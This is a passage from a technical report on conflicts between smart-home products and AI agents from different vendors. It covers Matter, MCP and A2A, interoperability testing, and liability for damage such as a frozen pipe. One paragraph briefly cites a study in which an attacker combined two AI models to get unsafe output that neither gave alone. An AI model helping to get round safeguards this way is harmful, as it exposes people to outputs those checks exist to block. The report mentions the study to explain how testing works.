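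The gap stops the heating from setting off the cooling, the loop that Wilson's coordinator could not break. But it applies only within one thermostat, so it wouldn't help with a separate heater and air conditioner. It also doesn't stop the two companies from changing each other's set points all day.

A thermostat may also have a hold, which keeps a set point in place when the thermostat's schedule would change it. The rules for writing a set point don't list a hold as a reason to return an error, so a hold seems to protect the set point from the thermostat's own schedule but not from another platform.

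Some thermostats record whether the latest change to the set point came from the occupant, a schedule or another source, such as an electricity company. This record could have helped the assistant when it found a set point of 16 °C that it had not chosen. However, the function is optional, and the categories don't identify a particular company.

Following the last command works well for people, because the most recent button press is usually the best guide to what somebody wants, but less well for agents that check the home at regular intervals. If one agent restores its preferred temperature every minute and another does so every hour, the first agent's temperature applies for at least 59 minutes of each hour. A vendor can therefore win most disputes by sending commands more often, even if the household would prefer the other temperature.

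### A network with several administrators

Matter's original Multi-Admin feature requires a household to share each device with each platform separately. In November 2024, Matter 1.4 introduced Enhanced Multi-Admin, which lets platforms share access to devices automatically after the user agrees once. By June 2026, matter-smarthome had found no platform that synchronised its fabric with another's.

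Matter 1.6, released that month, introduces a different approach called Joint Fabric. One platform invites another to form a single shared network. Once the second accepts, both synchronise a common record of the controllers, the devices and their permissions. Both platforms can then manage every device, including any the household adds later. They can also separate in one step, for example when a tenant moves out and the landlord's equipment stays behind. A Joint Fabric uses only one of a device's five places.

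The common record could help an owner trace a conflict, since it lists controllers that they would otherwise have to find in several apps. The list would be incomplete, because a device can also belong to other fabrics or take commands from its manufacturer's servers. The record CableLabs describes covers permissions but not automations, so an owner might learn that two platforms can move the blinds without learning that one opens them at 7:00 and the other closes them at 7:05.

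Joint Fabric also gives controllers access to more devices. Suppose a home has 20 Matter devices and shares six of them with a second platform. Only those six can receive contradictory commands from the two platforms. If the household merges the two networks, all 20 can, and so can any device it adds later.

CableLabs hopes that cable companies will join these networks. A cable company's gateway could then administer devices alongside Apple's, Google's and Amazon's platforms, and read data from every Matter device in the home. This could help a technician find a fault, but it would also bring in another company with its own aims. CableLabs serves cable companies, which stand to benefit, so a household may weigh the advantages differently than CableLabs does.

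Joint Fabric is optional and works only if both platforms support it. In August 2026, CableLabs was still calling on operators, device makers and platforms to adopt it.

### A suggestion instead of a command

The other important addition in Matter 1.6 is Thermostat Suggestions. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control* explains that thermostats have until now tended to execute "whatever instruction arrives". With the new function, a platform can propose a change and the thermostat can turn it down. In the baby's room, this might work as follows:

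1. The energy agent looks through the thermostat's presets and finds "Away", which the parents have set to 16 °C.
2. At 18:00, it suggests this preset, with a start time of 18:00 and an expiry time 240 minutes later. These are the three values in Google's *ThermostatTrait.AddThermostatSuggestionCommand.Request*, a page for app developers.
3. The thermostat stores the suggestion under an identifying number, with its start and expiry times.
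4. The thermostat compares the suggestion with the parents' preferences and the current conditions. One parent turned the heating up by hand at 17:50 and put a hold on it.
5. The thermostat stays at 20 °C and reports that it has an ongoing hold.
6. The energy agent looks for savings elsewhere, for example by running the tumble dryer after ten o'clock.

The suggestion would have expired at 22:00 if the thermostat had followed it, so the parents would not have had to find and delete it, as they would an automation that an agent writes and leaves behind. A suggestion resembles a lease in that it expires on its own, but the thermostat decides instead of a coordinator.

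tom-code's *Module thermostatsuggestionnotfollowingreason*, a reference page for programmers, lists eight standard reasons for not following a suggestion. They include a schedule, a vacation setting and an energy-saving event. Another is that the thermostat has conflicting suggestions and can't choose between them. If the assistant suggests a preset of 20 °C while the energy agent suggests 16 °C, the thermostat can therefore follow neither. Both agents would at least learn that another suggestion exists, which neither could know in the original dispute. But none of the eight reasons identifies the company that sent it.

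Matter provides a framework but leaves manufacturers to decide how the thermostat should choose, according to matter-smarthome. Two published examples show how much this could matter. The alliance describes a household that has joined an electricity-saving programme and wants its thermostat to stop other platforms from overriding the savings. In *Matter 1.6 Delivers Smarter Thermostat Experiences and Stronger Device Intelligence*, Sikdar (2026) describes a similar saving event, just as a home automation requests more cooling for an owner who has just arrived. The thermostat in that example uses a recent manual adjustment to work out what the owner wants.

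If the owner turned up the cooling by hand ten minutes before the saving event, one manufacturer's thermostat might give priority to the event and another's to the owner's setting. Both could comply with Matter, so a buyer would have to ask each manufacturer which takes priority on its thermostat.

Suggestions have other limits. A platform can suggest only a preset, so it can't suggest 18.5 °C unless the household has a preset for that temperature. Suggestions also apply only to thermostats, so they wouldn't stop the energy agent from turning off the heater's smart plug. Matterbridge's *Matter 1.6.0* lists them as an addition to the thermostat's existing functions, so a vendor whose suggestions are often rejected could go back to sending direct commands.

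The alliance leaves each company to decide when to support the new functions. Google's developer library includes the suggestion command, so app makers can prepare for it, but that doesn't show that any thermostat on sale can evaluate a suggestion. For now, it is reasonable to assume that a thermostat follows the last command unless its manufacturer states otherwise.

### Prices and power limits

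Matter's energy functions mainly help devices exchange information. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.5 Introduces Cameras, Closures, and Enhanced Energy Management Capabilities* describes a common format for current and forecast electricity prices and the grid's carbon intensity. Devices can use this data to adjust when they run. The November 2025 release also improved metering, made two-way car charging certifiable, and let electricity companies communicate a home's power limit.

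Neither function would stop the car charger, battery and heat pump from overloading the main fuse in the cheapest hour. All three would receive the same prices, and each alone draws much less than the fuse allows. A controller still has to divide the available power, as an energy manager does under S2.

### One request through two agent protocols

Matter connects platforms to devices. MCP connects an AI model to tools and data, while A2A connects agents to each other. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. According to Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), MCP has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation since December 2025, and the Linux Foundation governs A2A.

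Suppose a parent tells the voice assistant, "Keep the baby's room at 20 °C tonight, and do it as cheaply as you can." The assistant needs to control the heating and get a plan from the energy agent, both of which come from other vendors.

The assistant can use MCP to control the heating. The heating company runs a server that offers tools, which might include `set_temperature`. The assistant sends a request with the tool's name, the room and the temperature. The server passes the command to the thermostat and returns a result, including whether there was an error.

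In the July 2026 version of MCP, requests no longer rely on a continuing session. Each one carries its own protocol version, client identity and list of client capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), programmers download MCP's development kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. That figure covers every kind of software, so it doesn't show how many homes use MCP.

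The protocol could help with a contested heater. Clients should now identify themselves in every request, so the heating company's log could distinguish the assistant from the energy agent. Earlier servers had no information about which clients or models they were working with, according to research cited in *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026). But an app's name doesn't show which parent made the request or why.

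A server can also ask for more information before completing a request. The heating company could use this to ask, "Another app set this room to 16 °C at 18:00. Do you want to change it?" The assistant would get the parent's answer and try again. MCP supports this exchange, but the heating company has to decide when to ask.

The third feature is the handle, an identifier that a server creates and a client includes in later requests. The heating company could give the assistant a handle that reserves the thermostat until morning, and refuse changes from clients without it. This would work like a lease, but it would be the company's own design, so another manufacturer might use different conditions or offer no reservations.

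MCP also provides less shared meaning than Matter. Matter defines what a heating set point is, whereas vendors choose the names of their MCP tools. The research that de Santana and Cortiz cite found 755 name collisions for the term "search" alone. Two heating companies could both offer `set_temperature`, one expecting Celsius and the other Fahrenheit. An assistant would have to read each tool's description to know which unit to use.

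To get a plan from the energy agent, the assistant uses A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation explains the four main parts of the protocol, which would work like this:

- **Agent Card:** The assistant reads a description of what the energy agent can do, where to reach it and how to prove its own identity.
- **Message:** It tells the energy agent that the room must stay at 20 °C and asks for the cheapest plan.
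- **Task:** The energy agent creates a job with an identifying number and a status, which the assistant can check or cancel.
- **Artifact:** The energy agent returns the result, such as a plan to leave the heater alone and run the dryer after ten.

The assistant doesn't get access to the energy agent's tools, memory or internal plan. The A2A specification calls this "opaque execution". It lets competing companies cooperate without revealing how their products work. But the energy agent might later turn off the plug, and the assistant wouldn't have that information unless the energy agent included it in its reply.

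Small devices often can't run these protocols themselves. *Agentic IoT* (Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök, 2026) proposes that a more powerful computer in or near the home translate agents' decisions into commands the devices can carry out. If two agents shared such a hub, their commands could reach a thermostat as if from a single controller. The owner would need the hub's log to find out which agent had changed the temperature.

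Neither the tool request nor any of the four parts of A2A ranks the two agents or reserves the heater. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 agent protocols and finds that most handle message delivery and format well but offer little support for checking what a request means. It points out that MCP and A2A don't specify how agents should resolve an ambiguous request. In a home, "keep the room comfortable" could mean 20 °C to one agent and 18 °C to another.

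Two agents can agree on what 16 °C means and still want different temperatures, so better shared meaning would not end every dispute. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) found that two of the nine protocols studied let agents negotiate while running, but the negotiation concerns message format. It describes policy enforcement as an open research gap. The assistant and the energy agent could bargain over the temperature in ordinary A2A messages, as agents did over batteries in the power-network experiment, but they would first have to agree on a procedure and on what happens if they can't reach a deal.

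### Agents that bid for tasks

An older method, the contract-net protocol, did specify how agents should negotiate. Reid Smith published it in 1980 for computers working on a shared problem. One agent, the manager, announces a task and the conditions for taking part. Other agents send bids describing how well they could do it. The manager awards the task to the best bidder, which carries it out and reports the result.

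In a home, an energy manager might announce that it needs to cut consumption by 1.5 kW between 18:00 and 19:00. The car charger bids to slow down and still have the car ready by morning. The dryer bids to wait until 22:00. The heater in the baby's room bids to switch off, but its bid states that the room would cool from 20 °C to 18 °C. The manager chooses the dryer and leaves the heater on.

This method is good at finding the device that can help with the least inconvenience. But it requires all bidders to describe inconvenience in the same way, and a vendor could exaggerate the inconvenience to keep its own product running. It also assumes that the household wants to cut consumption. If the assistant announced a task to heat the room and the energy manager announced one to reduce power, the bidding would not determine which task mattered more.

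Yuan and colleagues say such older methods saw limited adoption because they were complex, took work to maintain common vocabularies, and were poorly compatible with modern software. Language models may ease the vocabulary problem because they can read bids in ordinary language. Companies could also build a bidding procedure on top of A2A, which allows extensions, but they would all have to choose the same procedure.

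### Several assistants on one loudspeaker

Amazon has written guidance for a narrower problem, in which one product has several voice assistants. The guidance is part of the Voice Interoperability Initiative, which Amazon started with other companies in 2019. A customer normally chooses an assistant by saying its wake word. Some instructions, called universal device commands, should work with any of the assistants, even if a different one started the activity. For example, a customer who sets a timer with one assistant can ask another to stop it. An assistant can also transfer a customer to another that is better able to handle a request.

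Universal commands settle a small but annoying conflict in advance. They work well for timers because hardly anyone objects when a person in the room silences one. A similar command for a whole home might be "leave the heating alone until morning", which any assistant would have to pass on to every other controller. With that command, either parent could have stopped the dispute in the baby's room as soon as they noticed it.

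The guidance doesn't resolve opposite requests from two people. It is also easier to apply to a loudspeaker than to a home, because the loudspeaker's manufacturer can choose which assistants to include and require them to cooperate. No manufacturer has that control over the different companies' products in a home.

### Fewer conflicts or more

The table compares the standards and methods by what they provide.

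| Standard or method | Connection | Shared meaning | Permission | Conflicting aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter Multi-Admin | Several platforms to one device | Defined commands and readings | Separate for each platform | Last valid command applies |
| Joint Fabric | Several platforms on one network | Same as Multi-Admin | One shared record | Adds no ranking |
| Thermostat Suggestions | Uses Matter | Presets, times and reasons | Uses Matter | Thermostat maker decides |
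| MCP | Agent to tools | Common request format, but vendors name the tools | Server checks access | Left to the server |
| A2A | Agent to agent | Common format for tasks and messages | Agent Card explains how to log in | Left to the agents |
| Contract net | Needs another protocol | Announcements and bids | Manager decides who can bid | Chooses a bidder, not an aim |
| Amazon's guidance | Several assistants on one product | Common basic commands | Customer chooses an assistant | Any assistant can stop some activities |

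Common standards can reduce conflicts by giving controllers the same information. In the loop between the heater and the window, neither product could detect the other. If both supported Matter, a hub could read the room's temperature and the state of each device, detect the loop, and keep the window shut while the heater was on. Without a common standard, someone would have to connect the two companies' apps before writing that rule. If controllers also gave standard reasons for refusing a request, an owner might not have to spend several nights switching them off one at a time to find the cause.

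However, the same access that lets one hub repair the loop also lets another hub reopen the window. With five platforms connected to one device, there are ten pairs that can send it conflicting commands, and a single platform may have several agents that reach the device through MCP.

Wider access therefore probably increases the number of possible conflicts while making each one easier to find and repair. Whether homes have fewer actual conflicts depends on how many controllers are allowed to change things without being asked. Counting conflicts in the same homes before and after a second platform was added would provide better evidence than any of these examples.

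Meanwhile, a household can connect a thermostat to several platforms, so that everyone can use their preferred app or assistant, but keep all its automations on one, as a user on the Inovelli forum advised. The last command will then usually come from a person or from a rule that the household knows how to find. The exception is a load controller with its own connection to the heating, for which the household needs a thermostat that can reject requests.

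## Testing products from different vendors together

A thermostat can follow the Matter standard correctly and still undo another product's changes all night. To find such conflicts before families do, testers have to run products from several companies together in one home. Several organisations already test household products, but most of their tests cover one product at a time.

### Who tests what now

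Vendors can thoroughly test their own device, app and cloud service together, and they can buy a few popular products from other companies to include in the tests. But they don't know what those companies will change in the next update, and they have little reason to pay for long tests for faults that customers may blame on someone else.

Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter certification* explains that a manufacturer seeking Matter certification sends its device to an authorised laboratory with a declaration of conformity and a statement of which functions the device supports. The laboratory then follows a test plan from the Connectivity Standards Alliance. The Alliance's *Developing a Certification Program for a New Feature* describes the equipment, a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) loaded with the official tests. These run automatically except where somebody has to press a button or set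 off a sensor. A thermostat test might write a set point of 20 °C, read it back, and check that a value outside the limits returns an error, all while nothing else is trying to change the set point.

The alliance also holds joint test events, and it won't certify a new function until three separate implementations have gone through the tests at one of them, although its own reference software can count as one of the three. Manufacturers bring unreleased products for a week and work through the tests with laboratory staff. Competitors attend the same event, but each runs its product against the shared tests, largely to find errors in those tests. A product that passes the full series needs no further certification testing, according to Silicon Labs' *Matter certification*.

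The alliance's Interop Lab in Portland, Oregon, comes closer to a real home. Its technicians set up finished products in a simulated household with hubs and apps from Amazon, Apple, Google, LG and Samsung. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Driving Innovation with the Alliance Interop Lab and Two New Certification Programs* lists tests of pairing, control from several platforms, long series of repeated operations, and recovery after a power cut. If a fault involves one of the platforms, the lab brings together the product's maker and the platform's owner.

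The lab's results also count towards the Apple, Amazon, Samsung and Google "works with" badges on product boxes (Connectivity Standards Alliance, 2025). Manufacturers used to run Google's test suite themselves, but Google's *CSA Interop Test Lab integration transition* set out a plan to accept only the lab's results for Matter devices from the beginning of 2026.

Tests like these can catch faults that lead to conflicts. Allion, an authorised Matter laboratory that sells testing services, found devices that failed to pair with several platforms until somebody restarted or reset them. It also found lamps whose brightness readings differed between apps. If one app shows a lamp at 30% and another at 80%, their automations will act on different information. However, the alliance's public descriptions of its lab mention no test in which two platforms' automations send conflicting commands to the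 same device.

Test events for energy equipment, including those for the EEBUS standard, have mostly checked that products connect and stay within a power limit. Installers are the only testers who work in the customer's home, and they normally check that the wiring is safe, the current clamp faces the right way and the new device responds. During an hour's visit in the afternoon, they won't see problems that happen later, such as the home battery discharging into the car at midnight.

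| Test | What it checks | Independent controllers with different goals |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own tests | The vendor's design | Rarely |
| Matter certification | One device against the standard | No |
| Alliance's joint events | Several devices, each against the standard | No |
| Interop Lab and "works with" badges | One device with several platforms | None described |
| Energy test events | Connections and power limits | Rarely |
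| Installer's visit | Wiring and basic operation | Present, but only briefly |

Software updates weaken even these checks. Under a programme from November 2024, manufacturers can release a bug fix quickly and recertify the device shortly afterwards, and trained companies can run the tests themselves. STMicroelectronics' *Matter certification process* describes another quick route, which doesn't cover updates unrelated to Matter functions. An update of that kind could give a battery a new export target, which could be enough to start a conflict with a water heater.

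### Covering every pair with 400 homes

Suppose a home has a thermostat, a window opener, a battery, a car charger and a voice assistant, and shops sell 20 models of each. Households could put together 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different combinations. At one day per combination, a single test bench would need almost 8,800 years to test them all.

Many conflicts need only two products, which makes the task much smaller. The five product types form ten pairs, each with 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of models, for a total of 4,000 pairs of models. A test home with one model of each type contains ten of these pairs, so covering all 4,000 takes at least 400 homes.

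A covering array is a list of tests that includes every pair at least once. In a smaller example with two thermostats, two window openers and two batteries, there are eight possible homes, but these four contain every pair:

| Test home | Thermostat | Window opener | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | B |
| 3 | B | A | B |
| 4 | B | B | A |

Thermostats A and B each appear with both window openers and both batteries. Each window opener also appears with both batteries. For the larger example, 400 homes can be arranged so that every pair occurs exactly once.

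One bench would take more than a year to test 400 homes at a day each, but a laboratory with ten benches could finish in 40 days. It could also start with the five best-selling models of each type, where covering every pair takes only 25 homes.

A single vendor has less to do. The maker of a new battery wants to test it with 80 products, 20 of each other type. Since each test home includes four of them, 20 homes are enough. The maker could repeat those 20 tests whenever it updates the battery's software. Keeping up with everyone else's updates is harder. If each of the 100 products is in use with two software versions, there are 40 variants of each type, and covering every pair takes at least 1,600 homes.

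### Faults that need three products

None of the four homes in the small example has thermostat A, window opener A and battery B together, so the tests will miss any fault that needs all three, even though they cover each pair. The larger example has 80,000 combinations of three products. Its 400 homes contain at most 4,000 of these, or 5%, and covering all 80,000 would take at least 8,000 homes.

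Some faults in homes arise only when three products interact, so testing the products in pairs can miss them. A car charger, a battery and a heat pump can together overload a main fuse that can supply any two of them. The vacuum that unlocked a front door did so by setting off a motion sensor linked to the lock.

Kawauchi and Ohta, in *Mechanism for 3-way Feature Interactions Occurrence and a Detection System*, looked for three-way interactions among 12 telephone services. They checked 120 combinations and detected 82 interactions across 42 of the combinations. But telephone researchers disagreed about whether any interaction truly requires three features.

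Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini, in *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection*, argue that none does, at least for features that consist of a condition and a list of actions. They prove that any conflict among three such features includes a conflict between two of them. Their example is a metro train with these rules:

- If there is smoke, raise the fire alarm.
- If the fire alarm is on and the train is moving, apply the emergency brake.
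- If the train is in a tunnel, disable the emergency brake.

The braking rule and the tunnel rule contradict each other. Anyone who tests those two in a tunnel with the alarm already on will find the conflict, although all three rules seem necessary for it when smoke appears in a tunnel.

Without the smoke rule, the alarm never comes on by itself, so a tester who installs the other two rules and waits will see nothing wrong. The tester has to start the test by turning on the alarm by hand. In a home, the equivalent could be walking past the motion sensor when no vacuum is there to set it off, or running a plain 3 kW heater while the car and the battery charge. Either test would reveal the danger without the third product.

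Pair tests can therefore find many three-product faults if they begin from enough different states, but testers have to think of those states. The proof also deals with facts that are either true or false. It doesn't directly cover quantities that add up, such as the current through a fuse, so a test plan should still include a few runs with every product switched on.

### What the telephone industry tried

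Telephone researchers needed a way to compare methods for finding conflicts. The 1993 benchmark by Cameron and colleagues grouped examples of feature interactions by cause, because problems with the same cause may share a solution. A researcher could apply a new method to the examples and see how many it handled.

In *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, Au and Atlee (1997) applied their own method to the benchmark. They could describe 15 of the 19 features and detect 11 of the 23 interactions, and they hoped to detect 15. One detected conflict resembles the overloaded fuse. Call waiting and three-way calling each need a piece of switching equipment called a bridge, but the switch allots only one to each line. The program found the conflict by counting the bridges in use.

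A result of 11 out of 23 is modest but informative, because other researchers could run their methods on the same cases. A household benchmark could start with the blinds and the burglar alarm, the battery and the water heater, and the camera on the switched-off plug.

The first contest for detection tools followed in 1998. Six teams entered, according to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000). They had five months to analyse ten features and about two weeks to add two more. *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (du Bousquet, 1999) describes the winning team's method. The team simulated a telephone network with four users, and a program chose the users' actions at random within realistic limits. For instance, nobody could hang up twice without lifting the receiver in between. Another program checked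 after every step whether the network still met each feature's requirements.

The team tested 78 configurations of one or two features, with about a million test cases for each. It reported 83 interactions, but the organisers did not accept 14 of them as valid. It also missed 19 interactions on the organisers' list.

Du Bousquet attributes the misses to the team's requirements. Hanging up ends the call for most features, but with call waiting it can be a step in a call that continues. The descriptions left the end of a call implicit, so the team wrote no requirement about it and could not have caught the problem however many tests it ran.

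The way the team combined features also affected the results. The program found two conflicts between call forwarding and the caller display when neither had priority, but only one when call forwarding had priority. A household coordinator with fixed priorities could similarly hide a conflict during a test, and the conflict would return if the coordinator failed. Testers should run the products both with and without the coordinator.

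Calder and colleagues reviewed a decade of this research and found that most studies had included few experiments, which mainly used interactions the researchers already knew about. They still rejected the conclusion that the field had failed, because the work had greatly improved understanding of the problem and tools in two contests had found unexpected interactions. They assumed that telephone companies were using some of the methods, though the companies rarely discussed it.

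They also thought companies were unlikely to test their services with one another's unless a regulator stepped in. They seem to have been too pessimistic about cooperation, since competing platforms helped build the Interop Lab. But the lab helps companies sell products that connect, and an overnight test of two products with different aims has less obvious commercial value.

### A test plan

Testers can start by grouping products that share a device, an environmental variable or a power supply. One group might include everything that changes or measures the living-room temperature, and another might include everything behind the main fuse. A program that analyses rules can suggest further groups. Testers can leave products that share only the internet router until later.

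The next step is to write down what must never happen, in terms that a sensor or a log can confirm. For example:

- The front door must never unlock when no resident is home.
- The house must never draw more than 13.8 kW for longer than a minute.
- The battery must never discharge into the car between midnight and six.
- A change that a resident makes by hand must last for at least an hour.

The contest winners missed conflicts because of assumptions like the last requirement, which may seem too obvious to write down. It helps to ask someone who didn't design the products to add to the list.

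Each product should then run alone under the same conditions. If it breaks a requirement by itself, the fault is in that product or in the requirement. These runs also show how much energy each product normally uses.

When the products run together, testers should vary the conditions that differ between homes. Two products can start in two orders and five in 120, and after a power cut they may all start at once. Commands sent through a remote server may arrive immediately or a minute late. Testers can also cause faults deliberately, which engineers call fault injection, for example by disconnecting the router while a window is opening or updating one product while the others are running.

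The small covering array also works for these conditions. Two start orders, two delays, and a connection that either works or fails make eight combinations, but four runs cover every pair of settings.

A test has to last long enough for a loop to repeat. The loop between the heater and the window took an hour. A half-hour test that began when the heater turned on would have shown the window opening once, which looks normal. When two power controllers update at slightly different intervals, they may disturb each other only once every 17 minutes. Three full cycles of the slowest likely loop are a sensible minimum, and a whole day is better because it includes dusk, bedtime and the hours when electricity is cheap. Heating and cooling products also need tests in winter and summer conditions.

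Testers should also confirm that the events they meant to test took place. Du Bousquet's team counted how often each feature became active, because a test provides no evidence about call forwarding if call forwarding never runs. Similarly, if the room never gets warm enough to open the window, a day without conflicts is very little evidence that the products work together.

Four measurements describe the result. The last column applies them to the heater and window.

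| Measurement | How to obtain it | Heater and window |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Count how often a product returns to its earlier state | The window moves 48 times a day |
| Energy wasted | Subtract what the products use without the conflict | Up to 36 kWh a day |
| Time out of range | Add up the time outside the agreed limits | 8 hours a day below 20 °C |
| Recovery | Time how long normal operation takes to return | It doesn't return by itself |

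Based on the earlier figures, the room is below 20 °C for eight hours a day. In every hourly cycle, it takes ten minutes to cool from 20 °C to 19 °C and ten more to warm up again.

Testers should set the pass criteria before testing, such as no forbidden events and no more than four unnecessary window movements a day. They should also publish the models, software versions and settings. A pass applies only to that combination, so a household that changes the window's opening temperature from 24 °C to 22 °C may be using a combination that nobody has tested.

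### Repeated runs for agents that vary

A language-model agent's behaviour can vary from one run to the next, so a single test run without problems is much weaker evidence about the next run than it would be for a device that follows a fixed rule.

Suppose an agent causes a conflict in a share *p* of runs. The chance of seeing no conflict in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can take the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5% as the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with *n* clean runs. For small *p*, the chance is about e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so *pn* is about 3 and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

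| Runs without a failure | 3/*n* | Exact bound | Possible failures a year, with one run a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% | 165 |
| 20 | 15% | 14% | 51 |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 11 |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | 4 |

Twenty clean runs can't rule out a conflict that happens about once a week. To show with 95% confidence that an agent unlocks the door wrongly in fewer than one run in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 clean runs. If one of *n* runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

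The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble conditions in real homes. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that related errors can make results look more certain than they are. If an agent remembers yesterday's test, today's run isn't independent. Erasing its memory between runs solves that, but then every run tests a newly installed agent, while a family may have had theirs for a year. Testers need both kinds of run, and they should treat a month of daily runs with the same memory as closer to one long test than to 30 separate ones.

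Variation also makes it harder to tell whether an update has fixed a conflict. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent methods for coordinating agents, which found that the reported effects of seven were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. If a conflict occurs on three evenings out of ten before an update and two out of ten afterwards, the update may have had no effect.

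### Why tests of single agents predict less

Engineers usually test parts before they test the whole. This saves work when a part behaves much the same once installed and the engineers know how the parts connect. Richard and colleagues argue that both conditions are less likely to hold for groups of agents. Designers of conventional equipment specify the connection between two parts in advance, so a tester can try the inputs it allows. Agents instead connect through messages that one agent generates during operation and another interprets.

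The examples come from military planning. One agent plans supplies, another a strike and a third intelligence collection. Each plan can be sound on its own, but the plans may assume different timetables or positions for the same forces. The contradiction appears only when somebody combines the plans.

In a home, an energy agent could ask a voice assistant to "go easy on the heating tonight" when the two interpret that as different temperatures. The assistant's vendor could test thousands of requests from people without ever testing that request from that agent late on a cold evening, after the parents have asked for a warm room.

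Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker combined two AI models. Each model alone complied with fewer than 3% of the attacker's unsafe requests, but the combination produced unsafe results 43% of the time. Low failure rates for each model alone therefore don't guarantee a low rate for the pair. The attacker was trying to cause harm, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary household agents would fail together.

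The argument is weaker for two products that exchange only Matter commands, because the standard defines what a heating set point means. Testing products individually also remains useful for physical limits. A 1.5 kW heater can't draw 5 kW, whatever an agent requests, and a thermostat that rejects set points below 16 °C will reject them from every agent. A vendor can test those limits once and rely on them in many homes.

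Testers have to run an agent alongside other agents to see what it will choose to do within the limits. Richard and colleagues suggest using covering arrays for this, varying factors such as how the agents are arranged and how they coordinate. They caution that small arrays rely on the assumption that most faults depend on only a few factors, which nobody has confirmed for such systems.

One proposal is to repeat tests of the whole group whenever an agent joins or leaves, because testing the newcomer alone provides no evidence about how the new group will behave. A laboratory can't do this for every family that buys a voice assistant. A hub could do part of the job by counting reversals in the first week after a new product arrives and comparing the count with the previous week's.

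### Simulation and real equipment

The number of tests quickly exceeds what a laboratory can run. Testing 400 homes 300 times each takes 120,000 tests, which would occupy ten benches for more than 30 years at one day per test. A simulation can run many homes in parallel and simulate a winter in an afternoon, although agents that wait for a language model can't be sped up as much as a simulated heater. It can also include tests that would be dangerous or expensive with real equipment, such as overloading a fuse or letting pipes freeze.

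But a simulation includes only the effects its designers put into it. If they forget that an opening window produces movement, the simulation won't show the window setting off the burglar alarm. They may also lack the vendors' real control software, so a simulated battery may respond smoothly when the real one would wait two seconds and then overshoot.

The contest winners ran into this problem when they followed their random tests with model checking. The exhaustive search confirmed that a requirement always held, but the team had restricted the simulated users' actions too much. With realistic users, the requirement did not always hold. Testing with a simulated family that never opens a window by hand could produce the same false assurance.

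Testing real equipment reveals slow servers, reversed current clamps and thermometers that give different readings, but it is slow, and the results depend on the laboratory room's size, draughts and sunlight. A useful compromise is to connect real controllers to a simulated house. A computer calculates the room temperature or the flow of power and sends it to the thermostat or the battery in place of the sensor reading. This tests the decisions and real delays of the vendors' software without heating a room or charging a car.

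Testers can use a full simulation to find the combinations of products that cause the most reversals or come closest to a forbidden event. They can then test those combinations with real controllers, and a few of them in furnished test homes. They should also add some combinations at random, because a simulation that omits an important effect will lead them to examine the wrong products. When a real test fails, engineers can replay the failure from a recording of every command, sensor reading and model response. Richard and colleagues note that a replay covers only what the equipment recorded. For example, if a window opened because of the temperature near it and nobody logged that temperature, engineers won't find the cause in the replay.

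## Who is responsible when products conflict

If tests miss a conflict that then damages a home, someone has to pay for the repairs. In an example from the tests by Wilson and colleagues, a power-saving service turns off the heaters while the owner is away, and the pipes freeze.

### A burst pipe in an empty house

Suppose a family in the European Union is away for a week in January. Their thermostat's frost protection turns on an electric heater in the utility room when the temperature falls below 5 °C. Another vendor's energy-saving controller switches off a list of smart plugs, including the heater's, whenever the house is empty. Both products connect through a third company's hub, and an electrician installed the heater.

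On the second night, the room falls below 5 °C. The thermostat sends its command and its app shows the heating as on, but the heater has no power. A pipe freezes and splits. When the weather warms, water runs through the ceiling below until a neighbour notices.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-saving vendor | The house was empty and the plug was off | The plug | Left heaters out of the list, or asked first |
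| Thermostat vendor | The room kept cooling after the call for heat | The call for heat, but not the power | Sent an alert |
| Platform | Both products and their commands | Whether to pass on the "off" command | Warned that a heater would lose power |
| Installer | The heater was near a water pipe | The wiring | Used an ordinary socket |
| Resident | The dates of the trip and what each product was for | The list of plugs | Removed the heater from the list |

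The hub had the most complete information because it handled both vendors' commands. But a command to turn off a plug looks ordinary unless someone has recorded what is plugged into it.

The installer could have prevented the conflict most cheaply by connecting the heater to an ordinary socket, which no energy-saving rule could control. However, the family may have bought the energy-saving controller a year after the installation. In that case, no professional saw the whole combination. The family did, but most people find chains of automations hard to recognise even after reading an explanation of them.

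An alert from the thermostat would have helped in the widest range of situations. If a room is still cooling an hour after the thermostat called for heat, something is wrong, whether the cause is another vendor's controller, a tripped breaker or a broken heater. The thermostat vendor can send that alert without any information about the other products in the house.

### What companies tell their customers

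Companies often leave the compatibility of different brands to the installer or the customer. The charger maker Indra tells customers that it doesn't advertise its products as compatible with home batteries. It recommends wiring and settings, but makes the installer responsible for confirming that they suit the home. It also accepts no responsibility for negative effects of reconfiguring the installation. Google similarly leaves users to check the automations its assistant drafts.

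Customers may expect more, especially if one company sold them the system. In *Solar and Battery + Charge Anytime* (2025), a thread on the energy supplier OVO's forum, a customer asked how to stop a new battery from emptying into the car. OVO had supplied the battery and managed the charger through its app. The customer thought the installers should have dealt with any electrical work during their visit.

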